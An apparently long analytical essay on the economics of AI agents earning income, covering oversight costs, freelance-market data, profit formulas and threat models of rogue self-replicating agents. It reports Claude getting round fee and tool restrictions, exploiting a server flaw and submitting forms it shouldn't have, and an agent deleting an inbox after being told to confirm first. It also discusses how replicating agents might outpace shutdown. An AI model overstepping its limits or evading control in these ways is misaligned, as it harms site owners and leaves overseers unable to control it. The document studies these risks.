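Choosing the work might take one afternoon. Every menu needs correcting and approving, so the time this takes grows with the business. Answering for mistakes takes time only when something goes wrong.

Stories about agents that earn money often omit some of these jobs. In the Mixergy interview about Felix, the agent credited with $177,417 in revenue, Nat Eliason recalls telling it to come up with a product it could make by itself and put up for sale. Felix built the website overnight, but Eliason had chosen the assignment. Felix also describes itself as "a junior employee with a blocker list", meaning a list of tasks it can't continue until a person acts.

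### What expert feedback added

Correcting drafts is the easiest of these jobs to measure. In November 2025, Upwork announced its Human+Agent Productivity Index and said that working with human experts raised agents' job completion by up to 70% (Upwork, 2025). The paper behind it, *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers 322 real jobs from Upwork's marketplace, in fields such as writing, translation, accounting and software.

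These were easy jobs by Upwork's standards. Each had a fixed price and a single deadline, and the post contained everything needed to do the work. Upwork says it excluded open-ended and highly complex jobs, which it considers typical of the vast majority of work on its site. Nine out of ten budgets were between $10 and $200.

The test worked like this:

1. An expert freelancer turned the job post into 5 to 20 criteria, such as a word count or the columns a spreadsheet must have, and marked which were critical or important.
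2. An agent did the job alone.
3. An expert passed or failed the work on each criterion and wrote comments. The job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion.
4. If it failed, the agent usually got the comments and one more attempt.

| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after feedback | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
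| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 11.5 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 12.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 14.0 | 71% |

The "up to 70%" is therefore a relative gain, and it matches the result for GPT-5, which had the lowest score without feedback. Feedback helped GPT-5 complete 45 more jobs, but it still failed about two-thirds of all the jobs. Claude completed 37 more, a gain of only 29% because it had completed more jobs than GPT-5 without feedback.

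Even these gains may not be entirely due to the experts. Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, and some retries would presumably have succeeded anyway. The experts also told the agent which criteria it had failed, then graded the new version on the same criteria. An operator who doesn't know exactly what a client wants can't give such precise help.

The agents had very simple scaffolds with no web access, and expert feedback can't make up for a missing tool. Yi and colleagues estimate that completion would level off at about 57% however many rounds of feedback the agents got. This estimate is very rough because they fitted three unknowns to three data points.

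### When a review is worth paying for

The paper's text doesn't include how long the experts spent on each job, but according to its instructions, each criterion was supposed to take less than a minute or two to check. A job with ten criteria should therefore have taken no more than about 20 minutes, plus the time to write comments.

Whether that is worth it depends on the price of the job. Yi and colleagues compare two ways of doing a job, one cheaper and one more reliable. The more reliable way is worth choosing if the job's value is above

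V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where c₁ and s₁ are the cost and success rate of the cheaper way, and c₂ and s₂ are those of the more reliable way. If an expert charges $30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $10. For GPT-5, which gained 14 percentage points, the threshold is $10/0.14, or about $71. For Claude it is $87. On this estimate, a review would lose money on a $30 job and pay for itself on a $150 one. The true thresholds would be higher, because someone also has to check the second attempt.

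Yi and colleagues conclude that agents should do the cheapest jobs alone, agents with human feedback suit mid-value jobs, and people should do the most valuable jobs themselves. These boundaries will move as models improve, and all three models tested are now well out of date.

Upwork makes its money from a marketplace of human freelancers, so it benefits if clients believe that agents need them. The paper's authors all work there, and the graders were freelancers who sell through the site. Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer and a co-author, told VentureBeat that "AI agents aren't that agentic, meaning they aren't that good".

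Upwork also has a reason to find out what agents can do. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, Rabinovich thinks the work on Upwork breaks down into roughly 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. If Upwork wants to sell these tasks individually, it needs to know which ones an agent can finish alone. The paper also discloses that it had no control group and used simple scaffolds. Its figures seem usable, but the headline uses the most flattering one.

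### Seventeen clients and a salesperson

Evidence that people do the selling is harder to find than evidence that they correct drafts. The Koerner Office, a business podcast, claimed that an OpenClaw agent was making $8,000 a month by itself, and the claim circulated in 2026. A company called Automation Labs disputed it in a Medium article, and ClawBeat published an AI-generated summary of the article.

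According to the summary, the agent sent 350 postcards to possible customers, which cost about $400 in postage and $20 in tokens. A human salesperson then closed all 17 deals, and an existing marketing agency did the work the clients were paying for. The $8,000 is revenue, so the salesperson and the agency's staff still had to be paid out of it.

These details have been retold at least twice, so they may not be exact. If they are right, the agent was still useful. It spent about $25 per client signed up, while Claude Fable 5.2 spent $156 per sale in Andon Labs' trial. But the $25 leaves out the salesperson's time, and one client per 21 postcards is such a good result that the salesperson probably deserves much of the credit.

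The same podcast featured another agent, Ron, which is easy to confuse with the first because of its reported revenue of $8,374 a month. Ron's owner, Robbie Houston, isn't a programmer. According to *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026), Ron spotted the opportunity, designed the service, wrote the copy and told Houston which buttons to click. In this case the agent made many of the decisions, and Houston carried out its instructions.

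Houston also supplied the audience. Summyt's *He Asked AI To Make Money. It Did*, a summary of the episode, says that Ron's first few attempts failed. Ron then collected the comments on Houston's TikTok videos, where about 200 people said they wanted an agent like Ron. Houston promoted the idea on TikTok and got 617 preorders. About 270 of those people became paying members, at an average of $31 a month. The agents in Andon Labs' trial had no such audience and had to buy advertisements.

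### Ten approvals a day

Approving an agent's actions takes time even when every action is fine. If the menu agent stops ten times a day to ask for approval, and each request takes its operator six minutes, the operator spends an hour a day on approvals. If that hour is worth $30 and the agent makes $40 a day after its other costs, $10 a day is left.

The approvals also limit how far the business can grow. With ten times as many orders, approvals would take ten hours a day. The agent also has to wait for each answer. If it asks at 11 p.m. and the operator wakes up at 7 a.m., a six-minute decision delays the menu by eight hours.

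It is probably safer to review a few requests carefully than to rush through all of them. Spending 30 seconds on each request would cut the hour to five minutes, but an operator who has approved 200 correct menus in a row may no longer be reading the allergen lists. If eight of the ten requests are for actions that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, the operator could review only the other two and spend 12 minutes a day.

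Some developers have already cut back on approvals. In Auto Mode, Claude Code chooses and runs tools without asking first. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that this mode has been the default since mid-August 2026.

If an operator wants to approve an agent's actions, the scaffold has to enforce the approvals, because the model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. Willison quotes a user who told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete their inbox. A payment tool that doesn't work until the operator enters a code is much harder for an agent to bypass.

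### What can happen without approval

Anthropic has published some examples of what its own agents did on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have;
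- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which it used to open web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

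A working agent could easily end up in similar situations. To compile a list of local builders for a client, for example, it might need data that a website sells for $20. If the agent gets around the fee, the job looks cheaper and the client may be delighted, but the operator could face a legal claim.

Approvals would stop some of these actions more reliably than others. A scaffold can pause before the agent submits any form, but opening a shortened link looks much like opening any other page, so a rule that covers only forms and payments would miss it. This case is also worrying because the agent got around a limit in its own tools, and an operator who cuts back on approvals relies on such limits.

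Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Testers can often use copies of websites instead, but an agent that earns income online needs the real ones, so its operator has to settle for narrower limits. The menu agent's operator, for example, could give it a list of approved websites and require it to get permission before submitting anything elsewhere.

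### Will agents need less oversight?

One view is that oversight will cost less as agents improve. Experts have less to correct when most first drafts are good, and an AI critic can do some of the correcting. The formula for reviews supports this view. If an agent completes 90% of its jobs alone and a $10 review raises that to 95%, the review is worth paying for only on jobs that pay more than $200.

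The Upwork results suggest this may happen slowly. When the agents retried failed jobs with feedback, Claude succeeded 23% of the time and GPT-5 19%, even though Claude had already completed twice as many jobs on its own. More capable agents may therefore make better use of feedback, even if they need it less often.

The other view is that law, safety and customers' trust will always require a person. The formula treats a failed job as worth nothing, but a failure can also do damage. If that damage is D, the review is worth paying for when V + D is above the threshold. With the $200 threshold, a $50 menu is worth reviewing if a mistake would cost more than $150. A reprint could cost that much, and an allergic reaction could cost far more.

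Better agents could also leave an operator with more mistakes to answer for. If the menu agent's error rate falls to a tenth while its orders grow a hundredfold, the operator has ten times as many mistakes to deal with. The operator is usually legally responsible, even if they have read few of the menus. Some restaurants will also want a person they can phone.

Both views are probably right about different jobs. Supplying context and correcting drafts should take less and less time. People will likely keep approving steps that can't be undone for longer, partly because marketplaces such as Upwork require some of those approvals. Someone will have to answer for mistakes as long as agents can't own money or be sued.

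The agent's income is still autonomous if its operator occasionally pays for a reprint, but not if the operator approves every allergen list. The operator may therefore have to choose between an agent that earns by itself and one that is safe to use for menus.

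## Costs, prices and profit

An operator's time is one of several costs that an agent's price has to cover. Someone also has to pay for the model, even when the client rejects the work, and for bids that lose. The expected profit on a job is

E = sP(1 − f) − m − h − w

where *s* is the chance that the client accepts the work, *P* is the price, *f* is the marketplace's fee as a share of the price, *m* is the cost of model usage, *h* is the cost of human review, and *w* is the cost of winning the job. The agent collects the price only if it succeeds, but it pays the last three costs either way.

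### Breaking even on a $200 job

The median RLI project cost $200 and the mean was $632.60. An agent breaks even when its success rate equals m / (P(1 − f)), where m is the cost of model usage per project, P is the project's price, and f is the marketplace's share of that price. This calculation assumes a 10% marketplace fee and leaves out the costs of review and selling. For m, it uses the limits the Center for AI Safety set in July, which were $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for other models.

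| Model usage per job | Success rate needed on a $200 job | Success rate needed on a $632.60 job |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 83% | 26% |
| $50 | 28% | 9% |

At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, an agent that spent $150 on every $200 job would lose about $76 per job. If it spent $50, it would make about $24.

These budgets are caps, so average spending was presumably lower, which would make breaking even easier. The calculation also assumes that clients pay nothing for work they reject.

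It is less safe to assume that the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive jobs. The six projects that Manus completed at the RLI's launch were worth $287 on average, less than half the mean for the whole test. If Fable 5.2's successes were worth that little, an agent taking every job would collect about $107 per attempt after the fee. It would make money if usage cost $50 per attempt but lose money at $150. Six projects are far too few to establish a pattern, but an operator should check which jobs an agent completes successfully before relying on its average success rate.

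Human time adds to the cost of the $200 job with $50 of usage. At $30 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $10, and half an hour of writing proposals for each job won costs another $15. These 50 minutes of work eliminate the profit by raising the break-even rate from 28% to 42%, just above Fable 5.2's score.

Model usage is also hard to predict from a price list. Liu and Li (2026) explain in their survey of research on agents' costs, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, that a coding agent's scaffold resends the earlier history to the model with each new request, and that the final answer accounts for only a small part of the tokens. In one study they cite, about 59.5% of the estimated cost came from text the model had already processed.

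The cost of the same task can also vary a lot between runs, because an agent sometimes explores a dead end or gets stuck making repairs. If nine runs cost $30 each and the tenth costs $230, the average is $50. An operator who set prices based on a few ordinary runs would charge too little.

### What happens when models get cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $150 of usage would cost about $11.54 a year later. The break-even success rate on a $200 job would fall from 83% to about 6%, and an agent with a 41.3% success rate would make an average of $63 per job instead of losing $76.

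How fast costs fall depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, a $150 cost would fall to about $46 in a year, enough to make the $200 job profitable before the costs of review and selling.

Operators often spend the savings from falling prices on a better model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, even though the price of reaching any given score has fallen. An operator who always wants the best model may see success rates rise while the usage bill stays about the same.

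The $63 profit also depends on the client still paying $200, and competition could bring that price down.

### Rivals with the same model

Suppose two operators run the same model with the same scaffold, and each agent spends $50 per job and succeeds 41.3% of the time. If one bids $200, the other can bid $190 and still expect a profit. They can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about $135, where neither expects a profit. If usage then becomes 13 times cheaper, the same competition can lower the price to about $10, which saves the client around $124 but still leaves the operators with no expected profit.

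An agent that gets better or cheaper before its rivals do can make money for a while. If one agent reached an 80% success rate while the others stayed at 41.3%, it could bid $134 and expect a profit of about $46 per job. But when its advantage comes from a model that anyone can rent, the others can switch to that model.

Lower prices would probably lead clients to order more work, but that would help an agent only if each job still made a profit. As long as jobs were profitable, new agents would have reason to enter the market. Agents are unlikely to be in short supply. Epoch AI wrote in October that the computing capacity being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

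Clients can also run the model themselves. At $50 an attempt and a 41.3% success rate, they would spend about $121 on average to get one good result. The agents' lowest sustainable bid is $135, which is $14 higher because of the marketplace's fee. An agent selling at that price has to save the client at least $14 worth of work, such as writing the instructions, setting up the tools or dealing with failed attempts.

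Many clients will pay for something they could get free. The builders who bought energy reports from Fable's Rescheck Desk paid $79 each for the output of a free government program. Clients also don't compare every seller, and some would rather pay more than change suppliers. Prices therefore needn't fall all the way to cost, but an agent can't count on keeping the savings from cheaper models.

### What has happened to freelance prices

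Little data exists yet on what agents charge, but the market they would enter has changed a lot. Most of the evidence is about human freelancers, many of whom use AI.

Demand seems to be weakening most for the smallest jobs. Upwork's management said in its *UPWK 1Q 2026 Conference Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that faster AI adoption had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 and below since late February. The median RLI project falls well within that range.

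Besides AI, management blamed tariffs, energy prices, interest rates and concern about war. It said that some small customers had turned to AI tools because money was tight, and called AI "marginally a net headwind" for the company.

Upwork estimates that AI puts about 10% of spending on its platform at high risk, down from 11% a year earlier. That share can fall because at-risk jobs have already disappeared, and Upwork says that AI-exposed jobs are declining the fastest. Meanwhile, AI-related work was growing by more than 40% a year and had passed $300 million on an annualised basis. Upwork had an interest in telling investors that AI would help it in the long run.

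Other counts show the same move away from small jobs. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a study by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. On Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell 21.9% over a year, but the number of clients completing projects worth $1,000 or more grew 13%.

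New sellers normally get their first reviews from entry-level jobs. If clients now use AI to do these jobs themselves, a new agent may lose its easiest customers because of the same progress that enabled it to do the work.

### More contracts, less pay for each

In July, Upwork (2026) reported that the number of contracts started for generative AI and creative production had grown by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13%. Huxiu dates these figures to the first quarter, but Upwork's press release doesn't specify a quarter. The release and the prepared remarks about small contracts both come directly from the company, but neither is a filing with the US securities regulator.

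Together, the two changes imply that total earnings from this work rose by about 65%, so demand grew. An individual seller could still have earned less if enough others joined in. Huxiu cites 2025 research by Freelancer that found generative AI projects attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. If every bidder had an equal chance, an agent that won one ordinary job in 30 would win about one AI job in 56. At a minute per proposal, the cost of winning a job would rise from $15 to $28.

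Earnings per contract can fall even if prices don't. Clients may have ordered ten pictures instead of 20, or paid for a quick correction instead of a whole design. Upwork also reports that earnings rose by 45% for freelancers doing more complex work with AI, and by 22% in professional services where experts use AI in their own fields. The company concludes that simple AI work may become less lucrative as it grows, while work that requires judgement pays more.

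OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, seems more encouraging at first. It found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details, which compare postings in the same subcategory and month:

- Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings.
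- The midpoints of posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.
- Hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

Higher rates and longer hours together would make an hourly contract worth about 43% more, close to the 52% difference in fixed budgets. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of contracts, but it suggests that clients were mostly buying more work. The study doesn't show that adding AI to a project raised its budget.

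A bigger project at the same hourly rate is no better a deal for a person, but it might be for an agent, because the agent's costs don't depend on how long the work would take a person. If longer projects are no harder for agents, as was the case on the RLI, an agent would profit more from one $1,000 project than from five $200 projects, provided it could win the client's trust and handle the extra communication that larger projects usually involve.

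### Do clients care less about who does the work?

If AI makes sellers' work more alike, clients have less reason to pay for a strong reputation. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, using 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 Upwork workers completed between January 2021 and March 2026.

Researchers built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts a worker wins in a quarter from the worker's hourly rate and what they call human capital signals, such as education, skills, past jobs and client feedback. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less exposure to AI.

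In the most exposed categories, the importance of human capital signals fell by about 7.8% relative to a category with no exposure, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew and were largest near the end of the period. In two further tests, workers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage in exposed categories, and demand there moved more towards cheaper workers.

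These changes are real but modest, and clients still care a lot about who they hire. Siddiq and Zhang took workers' hourly rates and most of their profile details from a single month, March 2026, although they rebuilt the feedback histories for each quarter. They couldn't observe people who had closed their accounts, so the study may understate the effect if the freelancers hit hardest by AI were the most likely to leave.

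This helps new agents a little, because a low price now matters slightly more and a long history slightly less. But an agent that later builds up a good record will also benefit less from it.

### Markets made of agents

Researchers have also built simulated markets in which agents compete for work. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, introduce one called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform scores each bid in proportion to

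q^0.6 · x^(−0.4)

where *q* is the agent's reputation, from 0 to 1, and *x* is its bid divided by the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 can charge about twice as much as one with a reputation of 0.5 and get the same score. The platform adds some random variation before it assigns the jobs.

Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, $727, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 earned $703 with winning bids at 74%, and Qwen3-235B earned $587 at 87%. Price cutting worked, but other strategies did too. The payment rule deducts nothing for the cost of running the model, so low bids look less risky than they would be for an agent that had to cover that cost.

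When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents trained less and undercut one another, and prices kept falling. Basing pay on the quality of the work, instead of paying a flat fee, led agents to train more.

Agents can also do many jobs at once, which lets those with the best reputations take much of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality in the market using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one participant gets nearly everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could then specialise. The agents in that test acted at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than from strategy.

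*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) makes the work and its costs more realistic. In its market, 25 agents hire one another for tasks such as editing documents and analysing data. The agent doing the work pays for the tokens it uses. It is guaranteed half of its bid, and the agent that hired it inspects the result and decides whether to pay the rest. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. The agents gained from trading, but disputes over payment persisted.

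These markets can show how a rule changes competition between agents when everything else stays the same, but not whether agents would make a profit outside the simulation, because the designers supply the demand. In AI-Work, new jobs with budgets arrive every round, and clients can't do the work themselves. In most of its experiments, the agents do no real work, and the software calculates quality from a hidden skill level.

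Diagon sets the reward for a task at five times what a baseline model would spend on it, divided by the task's success rate. A task that costs that model $1 and has a 50% success rate therefore pays $10. In a real market, competitors would try to take that margin.

### What rivals could not copy

To keep making a profit, an agent needs an advantage that a rival can't get by renting the same model. Speed gives it an advantage over people, but not over other agents that run the same model. Early access to a stronger model helps until its developer releases it more widely.

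A good reputation takes longer to copy, and it may let an agent charge more. With a 41.3% success rate and a 10% fee, each extra dollar in the agent's price adds about 37 cents to its expected profit. But reputation hasn't fully protected human freelancers. A study described in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* found that high earners had the steepest falls in work and pay after tools such as ChatGPT appeared. An agent that loses its account can also lose its reviews.

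Records of past jobs may be more useful because they can help an agent choose jobs. Suppose an agent's records let it turn down half of the jobs it would have failed. Its success rate on the rest would rise from 41.3% to about 58%. With $50 of usage per job, its break-even price would fall from $135 to $95. It could bid $134, just below its rivals' break-even price, and expect to make about $20 per job. A rival with the same model would have to take on a lot of jobs, and fail many of them, to learn which ones to turn down. Few agents have done enough paid work to have such records.

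Regular customers are probably worth the most to an agent, because it spends little to win them again and needs less explanation each time if it has kept notes on their preferences. But a marketplace already has far more customers than any agent on it. Upwork plans to offer all its clients human-supervised agents this year, so it could end up competing with the agents that use its site.

The customers may also be loyal to the operator instead of the agent. Ron got its paying members through Robbie Houston's TikTok account, and Houston would keep his followers if he replaced Ron with another agent.

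## Whether an agent could live off its earnings

An operator can keep an unprofitable agent running for as long as they are willing to cover its losses, but if an agent with no operator can't pay its rent, the hosting company switches it off. At current prices, an agent that rented its own machine to run a strong open-weight model would need about 180 to 220 accepted $200 jobs a month to cover its costs. An agent that bought cheap model usage from a host might need only five.

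### From income to more copies

METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" was the first detailed account of the threat model behind this question. In this model, an AI ends up operating with no one in charge of it, perhaps because someone stole its weights or its operator lost interest. It gets money and rents machines to keep itself running. If it earns more than it spends, it can rent more machines and run more copies of itself.

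The number of copies matters because agents with modest abilities could be dangerous in large numbers. METR pointed out in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that even "low-tech" threats could do significant harm if many agents carried them out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's 2024 analysis, goes further and warns that if an AI could replicate reliably, shutting down servers might not stop it, and people might never regain control.

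That depends on how fast the copies multiply. Suppose a copy costs $30,000 a month to run and earns $33,000. It would need ten months to save the first month's rent for a second machine. Qu and colleagues give the condition for survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

which means that new copies have to start faster than people shut down existing ones. If each copy took ten months to fund another but lasted only six months on average, the population would shrink. A copy that earned $60,000 a month could fund another every month, and the same rate of shutdowns wouldn't be enough. Small profits might therefore keep one agent alive without letting it spread.

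### The monthly bill

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. It has about 743 billion parameters. Its standard version fits on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to *GLM-5.3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models.

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H200 at $5.40 an hour, so eight would cost $43.20 an hour, or $31,536 for a 730-hour month. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing*, an older price list, lists a machine with eight H200s at $50.44 an hour. A market estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) was $6.88 an hour for one H200 on 28 November.

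An agent could instead pay a host for each request, as most operators do. Qu and colleagues cite a report that MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. The table assumes that a marketplace keeps 10% of each $200 payment.

| Arrangement | Monthly bill | Accepted $200 jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Own machine, Nebius | $31,536 | 176 |
| Own machine, CoreWeave | $36,821 | 205 |
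| Own machine, late-November market price | $40,179 | 224 |
| Cheap model from a host, $1 an hour | $730 | 5 |

The bills cover renting the machine around the clock but no other expenses, such as advertising, paid tools and refunds. At Nebius's lowest price for spare capacity, $0.79 per chip-hour, the bill would fall to about $4,600, or the pay from 26 jobs. But that price can change every 15 minutes, and Nebius can take the machine back.

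The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' real-money trial ran on stronger models than GLM-5.3 and took in a combined $826 in 77 hours. Renting one eight-chip machine for those hours at Nebius's price would have cost $3,326.

A single machine can work on many jobs at once. vLLM suggests starting with a limit of 32 simultaneous requests on some comparable machines. If the agent worked on 32 jobs at a time and each took a full day, it could attempt about 970 a month. About 18% of them would have to succeed to pay the rent at Nebius's price. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher success rate than that on the RLI, but its weights aren't public. GPT-5.5, which is slightly ahead of GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, completed 6.3% of the RLI's projects in July.

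Finding clients would be even harder. If the agent won one job for every 30 proposals, it would have to send about 29,000 proposals a month. Even at an 18% success rate, more than four out of five clients would get work they couldn't use, which would soon ruin any seller's reputation.

Small software repairs are a more plausible source of income, partly because GLM-5.3, which vLLM lists as a text model, is poorly suited to much of the design work on the RLI. At $50 a repair, the agent would need about 700 accepted repairs a month, or 23 a day. The agent might well have the skill to do them, but so would every other agent running the same model, and competition could push the price far below $50.

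Chip rents have also been rising. One-year contracts for the older H100 chip went up by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of chip by 17% to 21% on 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In the last week of November, the market rent for an H200 rose 14.7%. For an agent renting eight of them, that increase would add about $5,100 to the monthly bill, which would take 29 more jobs to cover.

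Although chips cost more, Epoch AI found that a given level of performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year. Both can be true because a smaller model can now do what a much larger one did before. An agent could cut its bill by switching to a smaller model, if that model was still good enough to compete for work.

### Why open-weight models matter

An agent running on Claude or GPT sends every request to the company that made the model or to one of its partners. Whichever company it uses can close the account, which leaves the agent without a model, however much money it has saved. An agent running on an open-weight model needs only a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on. A hosting company can still shut down the machine, but the model's developer can't withdraw the model.

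The developer's safeguards are also much weaker once people can download the weights. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says people can remove the safeguards on open models quickly and cheaply. They may not even need to, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

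The main limit is that open-weight models are less capable, though the gap depends on the measure.

- On Epoch AI's general index, they have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026.
- On 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it.
- On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the gap in October was six to seven months. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 162 for GPT-5.5, which came out in April, and 171 for the two leading models. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

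The best RLI score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November, so an agent selling its work with a model from the spring would be competing with agents running much better models. It could charge less, but it would still have to pay for its failed attempts.

If closed models learn to support themselves, and downloadable models stay four to seven months behind, people would have about that long to prepare before anyone could download a model that could do the same. The gap could widen. EconoTimes reports that US limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from November until 2027.

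### Self-sovereign agents

Qu and colleagues give the most developed account of an agent that lives off its earnings. They call an AI system a "self-sovereign agent" if it can keep itself running over the long term, paying its own way and making its own decisions online, with no need for people to stay involved. It has four properties:

- It does its tasks without people overseeing them as they happen.
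- It gets and spends enough resources to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- It can move, copy or restart itself elsewhere, so that no single company can easily shut it down.
- It can change its methods when its circumstances change.

An agent that covers its own costs has only the first two of the four properties. Qu and colleagues place it at the second of four levels, because closing one hosting account can still shut it down. The third level adds copying, and the fourth adds adaptation. Even at the fourth level, the paper assumes that a developer sets the goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that goal.

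Some researchers think agents that live off their earnings are a near-term possibility, but they name several barriers. Agents complete isolated tasks far more reliably than long projects that involve coordination and revision. They build on their own earlier output, so a small mistake can spread through everything that follows. When they change their own instructions or memory, they can lose abilities they already had. Few tests count both revenue and costs, so it is hard to know how close any agent is to breaking even.

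Some of this has become outdated since April. The paper cites the 2.5% success rate from the RLI's launch, and the best models now keep a simulated vending business going for a year. But Andon Labs' real-money trial left out the cost of running the models, so its results still don't show how far each business was from supporting itself.

The paper answers the objection that self-support is too hard by arguing that an agent needn't be profitable at everything, or all the time. It could live off one narrow kind of work, or earn in some periods and draw on its savings in others. This is a good reply for an agent with low costs. An agent that costs $730 a month to run could cover a quiet month with a few good jobs, but one that costs $31,536 a month and saves 10% of its revenue would need about nine profitable months to pay for one idle month.

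### Who would be responsible

When an agent causes harm today, courts look to the people behind it. In 2025, a US federal judge in Florida let a product liability case go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues expect this approach to work poorly for an agent that keeps running after its operator is no longer involved. If a copy of a copy, running on altered instructions, defrauds someone two years after launch, it may be hard to connect the fraud to anything the original developer did.

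One solution the paper discusses is to give agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's. A court could fine the agent, and the law could require it to carry insurance. The danger is that people would launch an agent to do something harmful and let it take the blame. The paper's preferred approach is therefore to let courts freeze or seize the agent's money while still holding liable anyone who materially helped to launch it or benefits from it.

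Seizing the money might be difficult because, according to the same paper, cryptocurrency wallets can't be disabled at the level of the payment system. Authorities would probably have to act where the agent converts or spends the money, such as at an exchange or a hosting company. That could work, but it relies on companies that the agent is supposed to be able to do without.

The first agents that live off their earnings may well have a developer who can be sued. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings: each copy of an agent keeps its own, all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the last two to appear first because developers profit from them. A developer who collects money every month is much easier to hold responsible than one who has disappeared.

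### What tests of replication have found

Success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations in AISI's RepliBench rose from less than 5% for the best model from early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models still did best at the early stages of self-replication, getting money and computing power.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. A real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps independently worked 60% of the time, all four would work about 13% of the time, though current models would probably do better than that.

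Two evaluations from 2026 focus on copying rather than earning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents copy themselves while managing a computer service, including when an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) looks at agents that spread by breaking into other machines. It says that agents acting on their own initiative face more barriers than agents people release deliberately, and that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate. But it warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents.

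### Whether honest income would matter

The best reason to treat income as a warning threshold is that earning it takes several abilities at once. An agent that paid its own costs for months would have shown that it could work reliably, deal with strangers and recover from setbacks, all without help. Researchers could measure this safely if an operator supplied the accounts and could stop the trial at any time. Past versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks set a similar threshold, listing autonomous replication as an ability that would require safeguards.

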